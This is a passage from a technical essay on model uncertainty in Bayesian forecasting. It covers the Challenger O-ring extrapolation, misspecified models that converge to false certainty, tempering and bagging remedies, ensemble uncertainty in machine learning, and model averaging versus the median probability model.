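The between-model share for the same 23 flights thus ranges from 9% to 87%, depending on which curves the analyst considers possible and how their weights are computed. Draper's approximations may partly explain the small increase in the second row. In the published discussion of Draper's paper, Murray Aitkin kept only the three models that use temperature alone and still found much more uncertainty than under the logit model. He used a different averaging method, which Draper criticises for using the data twice.

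Another discussant, Michael Lavine, asked what would happen if flights above 53°F kept accumulating while the list of curves stayed the same. The probability would concentrate on the curve that fits best above 53°F, the estimates of its parameters would become exact, and the variance at 31°F would go to zero. Lavine calls this misleading because the analysis leaves out the uncertainty of extrapolating from 53°F to 31°F. But if the true curve is on the list, the certainty is justified, because with enough flights even tiny differences above 53°F identify the right curve at every temperature. Lavine is in effect objecting to the assumption that the true curve is one of a few simple ones.

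Draper replies that the list of models should become finer as the sample grows, so that the probability does not spuriously settle on a single model. Then more data from flights in warmer weather need not produce certainty about what would happen at 31°F.

### When more data of the same kind do not help

The shuttle models differ slightly within the range of the data. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case in which the competing models agree exactly there. Observations can be made at x = 0 or x = 1. A hidden bit J is 0 or 1 with equal probability. At x = 0 every outcome is a fair coin toss, whatever the value of J. At x = 1 the outcome always equals J. All the data come from x = 0, and the forecaster has to predict an outcome at x = 1.

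Suppose two models, J = 0 and J = 1, each have a prior probability of 0.5. Both give any sequence of n coin tosses the probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the Bayes factor is 1 and the posterior probabilities stay at 0.5 at every sample size. One model forecasts 0 with certainty and the other forecasts 1 with certainty. The within-model variance is therefore zero, and the between-model variance stays at 0.25 however many tosses are observed.

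Young measures the uncertainty by entropy instead of variance. The forecast is a fair coin toss, so its entropy is log 2, or about 0.69. If J were known, the entropy would be zero. The mutual information between J and the outcome is the difference between these two entropies, so it is log 2 at every sample size. A single observation at x = 1 reveals J and reduces the mutual information to zero.

Calling J a parameter does not help, because observations at x = 0 carry no information about it.

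The result also holds when outcomes at x = 1 are noisy. If they differ from J with probability 0.1, the uncertainty due to J stays at 0.368 however many observations there are at x = 0. Observations at x = 1 reduce it quickly. Young proves that after k of them at most 0.6ᵏ is left, which is 0.006 for k = 10.

In practice a few observations may come from the informative place, x = 1. Suppose each observation does so with probability η, and there is again no noise. The uncertainty stays at log 2 until the first such observation arrives and is zero afterwards. The chance that none has arrived after n observations is (1 − η)ⁿ, so the average remaining uncertainty is (1 − η)ⁿ log 2. If one observation in 1,000 is informative, on average 90% of the uncertainty remains after 100 observations, 37% after 1,000 and 5% after 3,000. It takes on the order of 1/η observations before the data help much.

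Young proves a similar result for the noisy version. With the same noise and the same fraction, at least a quarter of the original uncertainty remains until n reaches about 780. For the shuttle, if each launch had had a 1 in 50 chance of taking place near 31°F, there would still have been a 63% chance that none of the 23 flights did.

Young uses the construction to criticise a common definition in machine learning. Researchers call outcome noise aleatoric uncertainty and uncertainty from lack of knowledge epistemic uncertainty. They often define epistemic uncertainty as whatever more data would remove, and usually measure it by mutual information. In the construction, all the uncertainty is epistemic by that measure, but none of it is by the definition, because no amount of training data removes it. Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into sample-reducible uncertainty, which shrinks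 with more data from the same source, and mechanism-reducible uncertainty, which shrinks only if the forecaster changes where the data come from.

One reply is that "reducible" only ever meant reducible by some data, in principle. Young accepts that this removes the contradiction, but points out that it makes reducibility depend on which data the forecaster can collect. Young adds that researchers rely on the narrower meaning in practice, for example when they validate an uncertainty estimate by showing that it shrinks as the training set grows. This dispute matters little for the claim that model uncertainty loses importance as data accumulate. That claim is normally about more data from the same source, and it is false for such data in Young's construction.

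In Young's terms, uncertainty about the risk at 31°F can be sample-reducible or mechanism-reducible, depending on what the forecaster assumes. If the true erosion curve is one of Draper's six, the uncertainty is sample-reducible, though more data would reduce it very slowly. If the forecaster assumes only that the risk never falls as the temperature drops, the uncertainty is mechanism-reducible, because flights above 53°F cannot show how steeply the risk rises at lower temperatures.

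Young also proves that when the models agree exactly within the range of the data, more data from that range never reduce the uncertainty due to J, the unknown model, and can increase it. In one example, two models describe a smooth random curve. They are identical between −3 and 3, where all the data lie, but one allows larger swings outside that range. At x = 4, the uncertainty due to J rose from 0.0115 with 2 observations to 0.0145 with 32, because the data fix the curve near the edge of the range and the two models extrapolate from it differently. The forecasts of M0 and M1 also moved apart as data arrived, but in Young's example the data never shift probability toward one model, which would end the disagreement.

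The increase is small and does not mean the forecast as a whole gets worse. On average, extra observations cannot raise a forecast's total entropy, so the uncertainty that would remain if the model were known must fall by at least as much as the uncertainty about the model rises.

Forecasters can use this result as a partial check on whether the models agree exactly within the range of the data. If the uncertainty due to J falls significantly as the sample grows, they cannot. In Young's simulations, a test based on this idea gave the right answer in all 20 runs, 10 with distinguishable models and 10 with indistinguishable ones. However, the test requires known candidate models, and a flat result is inconclusive because very slow learning also looks flat.

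Disagreement among fitted models is a poor substitute for such a check. Machine-learning practitioners often train several neural networks from different random starting points and use the spread of their forecasts to measure epistemic uncertainty. Young trained groups of eight networks on simulated cases of the noisy construction. When J is unknown, the best forecast at x = 1 is 50/50, and all the networks learned to make it. Their measured disagreement fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end, while the true uncertainty due to J stayed at 0.368.

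### How far theory can replace missing data

Forecasters who extrapolate often know something about the process apart from the data. O-rings are made of rubber, and engineers had strong reasons to believe that the risk of failure rises as the temperature falls. Draper argues that, because of this knowledge, adding ever more models to his method would not eventually leave forecasters with no information about 31°F. Any reasonable model added to the list would be consistent with the same relationship, which sets a lower limit on the forecast.

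In a 1991 paper, Lavine assumed only that joints erode independently and that the risk never falls as the temperature drops. He found that every probability of erosion from 0.33 to 1 at 31°F fits the data equally well. The lower end is the fitted rate at 53°F, the temperature of the coldest flight. It matches the lower end of Draper's 90% interval by coincidence, since Lavine's range is a set of equally good estimates, not a probability interval. John Pratt, another discussant of Draper's paper, thought the data show only that the probability is at least about 0.1.

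Theory therefore ruled out somewhere between the bottom tenth and the bottom third of the possible values. More flights above 53°F would have made the lower limit more precise, but the upper limit would have stayed at 1 regardless. The step from "at least 0.33" to an average forecast of about 0.9 comes from the assumed shapes of the curves.

Theory helps more when the forecaster combines it with a list of curves. A strict version of the rule excludes the no-effect model and any squared-temperature curve that turns down at low temperatures. Dropping both models from Draper's list cuts the variance from 0.0473 to 0.0245 (second row of the table above). Most of the extra uncertainty that Draper found by widening the list therefore came from models that engineering knowledge makes less plausible. Dustin and Clarke's list has six models without temperature, so the same objection applies to their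 larger variance.

When theory doesn't indicate the shape of a curve, a list of fixed curves may be unsuitable. Aart de Vos, also in the discussion of Draper's paper, recommends models in which the curve itself varies at random, so that the forecast becomes less certain with distance from the data. He notes that the forecast intervals are huge far from the sample.

Even the weak lower limit mattered for the decision to launch. If each of the six joints erodes independently with probability 0.33, the chance that at least one erodes is 91%. With Pratt's 0.1 it is 47%, compared with about 26% if temperature has no effect. Erosion alone does not destroy a shuttle, but Dalal and colleagues also estimated the probability of catastrophic failure and concluded that the risk was unacceptably high. Draper found that his wider uncertainty strengthened this conclusion, because it put even more probability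 on unacceptable risks.

A narrower forecast would have required a different kind of data, such as laboratory measurements of how O-ring rubber loses its resilience between 53°F and 31°F. Draper writes that apparently no sufficiently relevant studies were available the night before the launch.

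## When every model on the list is wrong

In the M0 and M1 examples, model uncertainty shrinks at the rates derived earlier because one of the two models is true. If no model on the list is true (the M-open situation), the posterior probabilities usually still concentrate on one model as data accumulate, but that model's error remains.

### Convergence to the nearest model

Let D₁ and D₂ be the Kullback–Leibler divergences of two models from the true process. On average, each observation lowers a model's log likelihood relative to the truth by that model's divergence, so it raises the log odds of model 1 against model 2 by D₂ − D₁. If model 1 is nearer to the truth, its odds against model 2 grow roughly like e^(n(D₂ − D₁)) with the number of observations n, however far both models are from the truth.

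*The Bayesian Way* (2025) gives the general result that, for a finite list, the posterior concentrates on the model with the smallest divergence, provided that only one model has it, all the divergences are finite and every model has some prior probability. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved a version for models with infinitely many parameters. If more than one model is nearest, the posterior may never settle down, as in an example given by Berk (1966) in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*. This cannot happen when the model is correct and has a single true parameter value.

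The posterior for the parameters of a single wrong model behaves similarly. In the review *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, Jewson (2026) explains that it still narrows as it would for a true model, but around the parameter value that brings the model closest to the truth, and its width no longer matches how much the estimate varies from sample to sample. For example, if a model fixes the noise variance at 1 when it is really 4, the posterior standard deviation of the mean is 1/√n, but the standard deviation of the estimate across samples is 2/√n. A nominal 95% interval then contains the true mean only about 67% of the time, at any sample size.

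In that example the interval is centred correctly but has the wrong width. A wrong centre is worse because the problem grows with more data.

### Bias against sampling error

Suppose an instrument reads 0.1 too high. Its readings have a variance of 1, the forecaster wants to estimate the true mean μ, and every model on the list assumes that the readings are centred on μ. The average of n readings then has a mean squared error of 1/n + 0.01, but the models account for only the 1/n term. Sampling error and bias contribute equally at n = 100, and at n = 10,000 bias makes up 99% of the mean squared error.

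| n | Reported standard error | Actual root mean squared error | Coverage of a nominal 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.316 | 0.332 | 94% |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.141 | 83% |
| 400 | 0.050 | 0.112 | 48% |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.105 | 11% |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.1005 | practically 0% |

With ten readings the bias hardly affects coverage (how often such intervals contain the true value), but with 10,000 the interval almost never contains μ. The ratio of squared bias to sampling variance is 0.01n, so error from a wrong model grows relative to sampling error as data accumulate, which is the reverse of the common claim.

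Posterior probabilities do not reveal the problem, and they can favour the model that forecasts worse. Suppose the true mean is 0, so that M0, which fixes μ at 0, makes a perfect forecast, but the biased readings average about 0.1. M1 has a probability of about 0.82 at n = 1,000, and at n = 10,000 the odds in its favour are about 5 × 10¹⁹ to 1. The forecaster then reports a mean of 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.01 and no disagreement between models. M1 is favoured because it can reproduce the distribution of the readings. The model "nearest to the truth" is the one that best matches the distribution of the data, and it can still give the worse forecast of the quantity of interest.

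The damage also depends on what the forecaster wants to know. A forecast of the instrument's next reading would be fine, because that reading will also be 0.1 too high.

One remedy is to add the bias to the model as a parameter with its own prior. If that prior has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the prior for μ is vague, the posterior variance of μ becomes 1/n + 0.01, which never falls below 0.01. More readings cannot separate the bias from μ, so this uncertainty is mechanism-reducible in Young's sense. The prior for the bias has to come from elsewhere, such as testing the instrument on an object whose value is known. Physicists already distinguish between these two parts of the variance. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, describe statistical uncertainty as decreasing with more data, and systematic uncertainty as persisting even with infinite data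 unless someone corrects the underlying assumptions.

Scientists measuring physical constants have often set the second term too low. *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 1986, reprinted 2002) describes Robert Millikan's 1912 oil-drop experiment, which measured the charge of the electron. Fifteen years later, his value turned out to be off by 0.6%, or three standard deviations, because he had used a faulty figure for the viscosity of air. This error shifted the result for every drop in the same direction, so timing more drops would not have reduced it.

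Agreement between experiments doesn't guarantee that their results are right either. Henrion and Fischhoff's other example is a parameter that measures how strongly certain particles violate a symmetry called CP. The six measurements made before 1973 agreed reasonably well. More accurate measurements since then have consistently differed from the earlier average by about seven standard deviations, and Henrion and Fischhoff report no explanation based on experimental procedure.

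A post on the blog Overcoming Bias gives overall figures from the 1986 study. Of 306 estimates of particle properties, 7% fell outside their 98% confidence intervals, instead of the expected 2%. In seven other series of 14 to 40 estimates each, the share outside ranged from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%. These figures show overconfidence, but not how much of it came from wrong assumptions, because they do not separate bias from underestimated random error.

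The later record for the Planck constant is more encouraging. Grégis (2018), in *Assessing accuracy in measurement*, plots the values that physicists have recommended since 1941. The values converge and their uncertainties shrink, but several times the error bars of successive values do not overlap, as between 1950 and 1952. Some misses are expected by chance, but Grégis considers these too frequent and too large, although he does not test this formally. He describes the progress as the gradual correction of errors. More measurements with the same hidden bias would have narrowed the error bars without producing this convergence.

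### Two equally wrong models

Biased readings look ordinary, so the forecaster can't tell from the data that anything is wrong. In other cases the data plainly contradict every model on the list, yet the posterior probabilities still settle on one of them. Grünwald and van Ommen illustrate this with a coin in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014). One model puts the probability of heads at 0.2 and the other at 0.8, and each has a prior probability of 0.5. The coin is fair, so both models are equally wrong.

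Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.8 model by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each tail divides them by 4. The odds are therefore 4 raised to the power of heads minus tails. With four more heads than tails they are 256 to 1, which gives the 0.8 model a probability of 99.6%. When the coin is fair, the numbers of heads and tails seldom stay fewer than four apart for long. After n tosses they typically differ by about √n, which is 10 after 100 tosses and 100 after 10,000.

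Suppose the forecaster wants the long-run share of heads. If the 0.8 model has probability p, the averaged forecast is 0.2 + 0.6p. Neither model has a parameter to estimate, so all the reported variance is between-model variance, 0.36p(1 − p). The true share is 0.5, so the squared error of the forecast is 0.36(p − 0.5)². The two sum to 0.09 for every p, so any fall in the reported variance comes with an equal rise in the squared error.

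| Tosses | Samples in which one model has over 99% probability | Average reported variance | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.090 | 0 |
| 10 | 34% | 0.031 | 0.059 |
| 100 | 76% | 0.010 | 0.080 |
| 1,000 | 92% | 0.003 | 0.087 |
| 10,000 | 98% | 0.001 | 0.089 |

Before the first toss the forecast is 0.5, which is exactly right, with a standard deviation of 0.3. After 10,000 tosses it is almost always very close to 0.2 or 0.8, with a standard deviation near zero. The forecaster has become nearly certain of one model, even though neither is better than the other.

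Checking each model against the data can show that they are all wrong, which posterior probabilities cannot do. Under the 0.8 model, 100 tosses produce 80 heads on average with a standard deviation of 4, so 50 heads is 7.5 standard deviations below the mean. The 0.2 model fits the data just as badly.

When one model is slightly less wrong than the other, the odds eventually favour it, but slowly. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, compare models of 0.42 and 0.6 for a fair coin. The 0.42 model is nearer to the truth, and the log odds in its favour grow by an average of about 0.0074 per toss. Their standard deviation after n tosses is about 0.36√n, so the average log odds exceed one standard deviation only after about 2,400 tosses. At 1,000 tosses, Yang and Zhu find that 14.8% of samples give the worse model a probability above 99%. This happens in more than 1% of samples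 at every size from 36 to 11,611 tosses.

If the true model were on the list and had no parameters to estimate, the chance that the data would favour a given rival over it by 99 to 1 or more could not exceed 1 in 99, at any sample size.

### When the certainty is harmless

Yang and Zhu classify what happens in very large samples when two models are equally far from the truth. The type of behaviour depends on whether the best-fitting versions of the two models are the same, not on whether the models are right or wrong.

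If the models overlap around the best-fitting value, each model's posterior probability approaches a fixed value between 0 and 1 as the sample grows. For a fair coin, suppose one model allows any probability of heads from 0.4 to 0.6 and the other any from 0 to 1, each with a uniform prior. The narrower model's posterior probability approaches 5/6.

If the models meet only at their boundary, their posterior probabilities never settle as the sample grows. In Yang and Zhu's example, the data are normal with mean 0, and one model requires a negative mean while the other requires a positive one. If both models use the correct variance, the posterior probability of either model in a large sample is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. One dataset may give 0.03 and the next 0.9. This does little harm to forecasts, because both models estimate a mean very close to 0 and so make nearly the same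 forecast.

If the best-fitting versions remain distinct, one model ends up with a probability near 1 and the other near 0, and the sample determines which is which. Yang and Zhu call this behaviour "ugly". For a fair coin and two models that put the probability of heads at 0.4 and 0.6, each model's probability stays between 1% and 99% in 27% of samples at 1,000 tosses, 9% at 10,000 and 0.9% at a million. The between-model variance is p(1 − p)d², where p is one model's probability and d is the difference between the two forecasts. As p approaches 0 or 1, this variance shrinks towards 0 even though d remains large.

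### Evolutionary trees, economies and brains

Yang and Zhu developed their theory to explain a puzzle in evolutionary biology. Biologists infer the tree of descent of a group of species from their DNA, and Bayesian methods give each possible tree a posterior probability. These probabilities are often so close to 100% that biologists commonly report only the lower ones. The first such analysis used 739 DNA sites from five species of apes and gave one tree a probability of 0.9999. Yet using different species, or protein sequences instead of the DNA that encodes them, can produce conflicting trees, each with very high probability.

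Every tree comes with a simplified model of how DNA changes along its branches. Yang and Zhu simulated DNA in which some sites evolve faster than others and analysed it with a model in which all sites evolve at the same rate. When the four simulated species had split all at once, none of the three possible two-way branching trees was better than the others. The method still tended to put nearly all the probability on one of them, as the theory predicted.

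In another simulation, the true tree had a very short internal branch. It was the least wrong option, so the method would favor it given enough data. But with 10,000 sites and a nominal error level of 1%, the method rejected the true tree in 25.0% of datasets and accepted a wrong one in 16.6%. Yang and Zhu estimate that this false confidence occurs over a range wider than 1,000 to 100,000 sites.

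They also consider a rival explanation, that neighbouring sites evolve together and so contain less information than the models assume. If so, the problem should be worse in protein-coding DNA, where sites interact more, but they point to evidence that non-coding DNA gives the more extreme probabilities.

Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, found similar behaviour outside biology. Their first example is Smets and Wouters' model of the economy, which central banks use as a starting point for their own models. Smets and Wouters had compared a base version with eight variants that fix certain parameters. One variant received a probability of 0.99, but they continued their analysis with the base version. Oelrich and colleagues made 1,000 artificial datasets by resampling blocks of the original time series and recalculated the probabilities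 for each. In 35% of these datasets one model received a probability above 0.99, but it was not always the same model, and five different models did so in at least one dataset.

The second case concerns brain scans of 25 people listening to speech. The original researchers had asked which of three brain regions the sound signal enters, and one region had received a probability of 1.00. Oelrich and colleagues resampled the subjects and found that a non-negligible share of the resamples conclusively supported a different region.

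Resampling only approximates the variation between new datasets, and a Bayesian can object that a posterior probability is conditional on the observed data. But a forecaster who reports a probability of 0.99 invites readers to expect a similar dataset to lead to much the same conclusion.

Oelrich and colleagues also derive how much the log Bayes factor between two linear regressions varies from sample to sample. It varies more when the models' best approximations to the truth are far apart, when each model has flexibility that the other lacks, and when the models underestimate the noise. Suppose two models have no free parameters, their forecasts are half a noise standard deviation apart, and the truth lies midway between them. With 100 observations, one model gets over 99% of the posterior probability in about 36% of samples. If the true noise standard deviation is twice what the models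 assume, that share rises to about 65%.

Comparisons between many similar models, such as regressions that differ by one predictor, should be less affected because the models share most of their flexibility. Draper advises analysts to include very different models to capture the full uncertainty. Oelrich and colleagues warn that if such a list is short and its models are far apart, the probabilities are likely to be overconfident.

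### Repairs and what they cost

The simplest fix is to enlarge the list. Adding a fair coin to the 0.2 and 0.8 models, or allowing any probability between them, removes the problem. Biologists have tried a similar fix for evolutionary trees by giving some prior probability to trees in which several species split at the same time. Yang and Zhu object that such splits may be biologically implausible, and that the results then depend heavily on the prior.

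For regressions, allowing intermediate values is not enough. Grünwald and van Ommen generated data by tossing a fair coin for each point. On heads, the input x was random and the outcome y was pure noise around 0. On tails, both x and y were exactly 0. The models were polynomials of increasing degree, and all assumed the same amount of noise at every x. A flat line at 0 was the simplest model and the closest to the truth, yet the posterior shifted to increasingly complicated curves as the sample grew. In a version with normally distributed predictors, the squared error was about three times that of the best model until around 100 observations.

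The complicated curves won because their average gave very precise forecasts at x = 0, where half the data lay, and this outweighed their errors elsewhere. The example does not meet the conditions of the theorems about convergence to the nearest model. Other standard ways of choosing a model, including BIC and cross-validation (which tests models on data held back from fitting), also had severe problems with these data. To guarantee convergence as fast as with a correct model, the analyst would have to include all possible mixtures of the listed distributions, which Grünwald and van Ommen consider impractical.

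Their own remedy is to temper the likelihood by raising the probability of each observation to a power w between 0 and 1, so that n observations count as only wn. With w = 1 this is ordinary Bayesian inference, and with w = 0 the data have no influence. Their method, SafeBayes, picks the w that would have best predicted each observation from the earlier ones. It scores the predictions of individual models in the posterior instead of their averaged prediction. On the polynomial data it chose a w of about 0.4 and performed well.

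How well a fixed power works depends on what is wrong with the model:

- When the model assumes a noise variance of 1 and the true variance is 4, w = 1/4 gives intervals of exactly the right width at every sample size.
- For the coin, w = 0.1 only delays the false certainty. One model has over 99% probability in about 0.1% of samples at 100 tosses, but in 74% at 10,000.
- For the biased instrument, 95% coverage would require w to be about 0.55 at 100 readings and 0.03 at 10,000. The readings themselves give no hint of this, because they look just like the readings of an accurate instrument.

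Tempering discards information, which is a disadvantage when the model is right. In Grünwald and van Ommen's experiments, though, SafeBayes was hardly worse than ordinary Bayesian inference when the model was correct, and sometimes better. They tried four versions, of which one was uncompetitive and none of the others was clearly best. One version gave good forecasts but understated their accuracy. They also note that ordinary Bayesian inference is still better for someone who cares only about the probability given to each new observation, since its averaged forecast did well by that standard despite its poor squared error.

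Jewson's review covers several ways of choosing the power, including matching the coverage that intervals would have in repeated samples. In general, no single power gives the right width for every parameter at once, so some methods adjust the shape of the posterior directly. Others replace the likelihood with a measure of fit that is less sensitive to outliers. When the model is wrong, this changes the parameter value the analysis converges to, and the analyst then has to calibrate the scale of the new measure separately. Jewson describes the field as new and fast moving, and adds that a better model would remove many of these problems.

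Oelrich and colleagues mention bagging as an alternative, in connection with work by Huggins and Miller. The analyst resamples the data many times with replacement, computes a posterior for each resample and averages them. Suppose 55 of 100 tosses are heads. The ordinary posterior odds in favour of the 0.8 model are about a million to one. Bagging gives that model a probability of about 84%, because roughly one resample in six has too few heads to favour it. The averaged forecast is then 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.22, which is slightly larger than the actual error of 0.20.

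Yang and Zhu report that with bagging, the share of resamples favouring one model for the fair coin becomes uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 in large samples, rather than settling at a half. A probability beyond 99% in either direction would then occur in about 2% of samples, instead of 98%. The analyst has to repeat the whole analysis for each resample, which Oelrich and colleagues note can be very slow for complex models. They suggest studying whether analysts could reweight the results of a single run instead. Bagging also does not correct for the biased instrument, since every resample contains the same bias.

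Another approach is to stop using posterior probabilities as weights. Stacking, for instance, does this, and its weights do not necessarily concentrate on a single model as the sample grows.

### Bias in machine-learning estimates of uncertainty

Machine-learning methods face the same problem in another form. Some practitioners train several networks from different starting points and measure epistemic uncertainty by the spread among them. Each network often forecasts a noise variance as well as a mean, and the average of the noise variances estimates aleatoric uncertainty. This is the variance identity with networks in place of models.

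Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that such estimates are fundamentally incomplete because they leave out bias. A network learns the noise variance from the differences between its forecasts and the outcomes. If its forecast misses the true mean by 0.3 and the true noise variance is 0.04, the average squared difference is 0.04 + 0.3² = 0.13, so its estimate of the noise variance is more than three times the true value. If all the networks make about the same error, their forecasts differ little and the epistemic estimate is close to zero.

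To demonstrate this, Jiménez and colleagues simulated data from a curve that oscillates rapidly with almost no noise on the left and is smooth but noisy on the right. They trained ten networks, which failed to follow the curve on the left, greatly overestimated the noise there and made largely similar predictions. The networks were flexible enough to represent the true curve, but they were biased by the limited data and by regularisation, the techniques that keep a network from fitting noise.

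Mislabelling the squared bias as irreducible noise may matter little when predicting a single outcome, because the reported total uncertainty still includes it. It matters a great deal for a long-run average, where only the epistemic estimate counts, because that estimate omits the bias. The label is also misleading because a better model could reduce the error.

The spread is also too small. All the networks train on the same data, so their disagreement shows only the effect of their random starting points. Jiménez and colleagues estimated the full variation by training networks on 20 separate datasets with 10 starting points each. Every method they tested gave an epistemic estimate below this benchmark, including both the standard ensemble and ensembles trained on resampled data. They recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds, checking for bias separately with held-out data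 or expert knowledge, and using several methods together.

Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, replies that such estimates can still be trustworthy in a narrower sense, which he calls epistemic calibration. Suppose half the networks in an ensemble give a yes-or-no event a probability of 0.6 and half give it 0.8, so the mean is 0.7 and the variance is 0.01. The ensemble is epistemically calibrated if, among all cases that receive the same set of forecasts, the event occurs as often as the mean forecast predicts, which is 70% of the time for this set. The average squared distance of the individual forecasts from the true frequency is then 0.01, equal to the reported variance. If the event occurred 90% of the time, that distance would be 0.05, five times the reported variance.

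Hoarau also proves that in a calibrated ensemble, the spread contains no information about the outcome beyond what the mean provides. He sees his result as complementary to the earlier critique by Jiménez and colleagues. They argue that bias makes it impossible to estimate epistemic uncertainty globally, while he holds that forecasts can be trusted locally if they pass the test. His estimate of the calibration error converges to the true error as data accumulate.

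The guarantee applies to groups of cases. If half the cases with a mean forecast of 0.7 have a true probability of 1 and the other half 0.4, the event occurs 70% of the time and the ensemble passes the test, although every forecast is off by 0.3. The test also requires observed outcomes under the conditions of the forecast, which nobody had for a shuttle launch at 31°F. Haußmann and colleagues note that forecasts of new observations are the easiest to check, because each observation either falls inside the interval or does not. Nobody observes the charge of the electron directly like this, so exposing a bias like Millikan's requires a different measurement, such as a better value for the viscosity of air.

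## When one model is enough: Bayesian answers

A forecaster can drop all models but one if the others would change neither the forecast nor its stated uncertainty. Kass and Raftery (1995) give two conditions under which one model may be enough: its posterior probability is close to 1, or the models that share most of the probability agree about the quantity of interest. In either case the between-model variance is small. But a wrong model's posterior probability can also approach 1. Analysts also often have to report a forecast before either condition holds, and Bayesian statisticians disagree about what they should do in that case.

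### Averaging and Occam's window

Kass and Raftery advise analysts to average over the models and, if possible, to avoid selecting one before making a decision. The expected result of an action depends on everything the decision-maker doesn't know, including which model is right, so selecting a model first hides part of the risk.

With datasets of ordinary size, the posterior probability is often spread over many models. *A brief overview of Bayesian Model Averaging* (Sroka, Lee and colleagues, 2006) summarises two examples. In a trial with usable data on 304 liver patients, the most probable survival model had 17% of the posterior probability, and a previously published model had 5%. In a regression of body fat on 13 body measurements, the top model had 14% and the top ten together had 57%.

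Raftery (1995), in *Bayesian Model Selection in Social Research*, estimated the coefficient for the probability of imprisonment from data on crime and punishment with 15 candidate predictors. Stepwise regression, which adds and removes predictors one at a time, gave −0.19 with a standard error of 0.07. The regression with all the predictors gave −0.30. Averaging over the models gave −0.24 with a standard deviation of 0.10, so the variance was about twice what the stepwise model implied.

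Fifteen candidate predictors already allow 32,768 regressions, so Madigan and Raftery proposed Occam's window, which drops every model whose posterior probability is less than, say, a twentieth of the best model's. A strict version also drops any model that contains a simpler and more probable one. In the crime data, the basic version kept 51 models and the strict version kept 14. Raftery reports that the basic version has matched averaging over every model in forecasting new data, while the strict version has done slightly worse.

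One model is enough when it is the only one left in the window. Raftery simulated 100 observations with 50 candidate predictors. When none had any effect, the strict window kept five almost equally probable models, including the one with no predictors, whereas stepwise regression found four "significant" predictors. When one predictor explained 20% of the variance, only the correct model remained. When it explained 10%, two models remained, one of them with an irrelevant extra predictor.

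But the strict window can be badly wrong in small samples. In the earlier example, M0 fixes a mean at 0, M1 estimates it, and the observed average stays at 0.3. From 1 to 43 observations, M0 is more probable, so the strict window drops M1 and leaves a forecast of exactly 0 with no uncertainty. It keeps both models from 44 to 120 observations, and only M1 after that. The basic window keeps both models up to 120 observations, which is much closer to full averaging.

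In a comment on the tutorial by Hoeting and colleagues, Edward George noted that the window can also miss probability spread over many similar models. Suppose one model has a probability of 0.3 and a hundred near-copies of a rival have 0.007 each. Each copy is more than 20 times less probable than the leader, so the window excludes them all, although together they hold 70% of the probability.

In another comment on the tutorial, Draper doubts that averaging always gains much. Among the liver patients held back for testing, 81% of those classed as high-risk by averaging died, compared with 75% for the stepwise model and 72% for the most probable model. Draper gave these figures standard errors of 5 to 6 percentage points and called the result "hardly a rousing victory". He expects the gain to depend mainly on the number of observations per candidate predictor, and to be small with tens of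 thousands of observations and only dozens of predictors.

The main objection to Bayesian model averaging is that its weights are only as good as the list of models and the priors, and more observations do not resolve this. When every listed model is wrong, the average can become as overconfident as a single model.

### The median probability model

Sometimes an organisation has to use one model repeatedly, for example because it can't maintain a whole collection. Barbieri and Berger (2004), in *Optimal Predictive Model Selection*, show that the model with the highest posterior probability is often not the best one for forecasting.

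For each predictor, they add up the posterior probabilities of all the models that include it. The median probability model contains exactly those predictors for which this sum is at least a half. Suppose there are three nested models:

| Model | Posterior probability | Expected extra loss |
|---|---|---|
| No predictors | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| x₁ only | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 0.35 | 0.58 |

The probability that x₁ belongs in the model is 0.25 + 0.35 = 0.60, and for x₂ it is 0.35. The median probability model therefore contains only x₁, although it is the least probable of the three models. The last column is the expected squared distance from the averaged forecast, assuming the two predictors are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1 and an estimated coefficient of 1.

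Averaging multiplies each coefficient by the probability that its predictor belongs in the model, here 0.60 and 0.35. A single model has to multiply each coefficient by 1 or 0. The median probability model is the single model closest to the average because it rounds each probability to 1 or 0, whichever is nearer.

Barbieri and Berger's proof requires normal linear models, squared-error loss and predictors that are uncorrelated in both the data and future cases. The estimate of each coefficient must not depend on which other predictors are in the model, and the median probability model must be one of the models considered. For nested models the predictors may be correlated, provided that future cases resemble the data and that each model's estimates are the least-squares estimates multiplied by the same constant for every model.

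If a model has a probability above a half, it is both the most probable model and the median probability model. The two can therefore differ only when no model has a probability above a half, and in large samples they usually coincide.

Barbieri and Berger tested the choices on a curve that no model on the list could reproduce exactly, because it needs infinitely many terms. The table gives the average loss under one of their three priors.

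| Observations | Noise variance | Most probable model | Median probability model | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| 2,000 | 3 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The median probability model was 9% better than the most probable one at n = 30 and 4% better at n = 2,000. It also used more terms (16 versus 10 at n = 30). Under one of the other priors, averaging did clearly better than either single model. Barbieri and Berger recommend averaging whenever possible, and see little sense in choosing a model for a single forecast.

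The main objection to the median probability model is that it can work poorly when predictors are correlated, as real predictors usually are. Suppose three thermometers give nearly identical readings. Three models, each using a different thermometer, have a probability of 0.3 each, and a model without temperature has 0.1. Each thermometer has a 0.3 probability of being in the model, so the median probability model leaves temperature out, although the probability that temperature matters is 0.9.

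Barbieri, Berger and colleagues (2018) studied this weakness in *The Median Probability Model and Correlated Variables*. They show that, when a predictor has exact copies and the prior is of a common type, the best single model includes at least one copy if the copies' joint probability exceeds a half. From theory and a numerical study of two correlated predictors, they conclude that correlation can make the median probability model's forecasts slightly worse, but makes the most probable model's forecasts worse by more. On that evidence, correlation among predictors is not a reason to prefer the most probable model.

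### One large model

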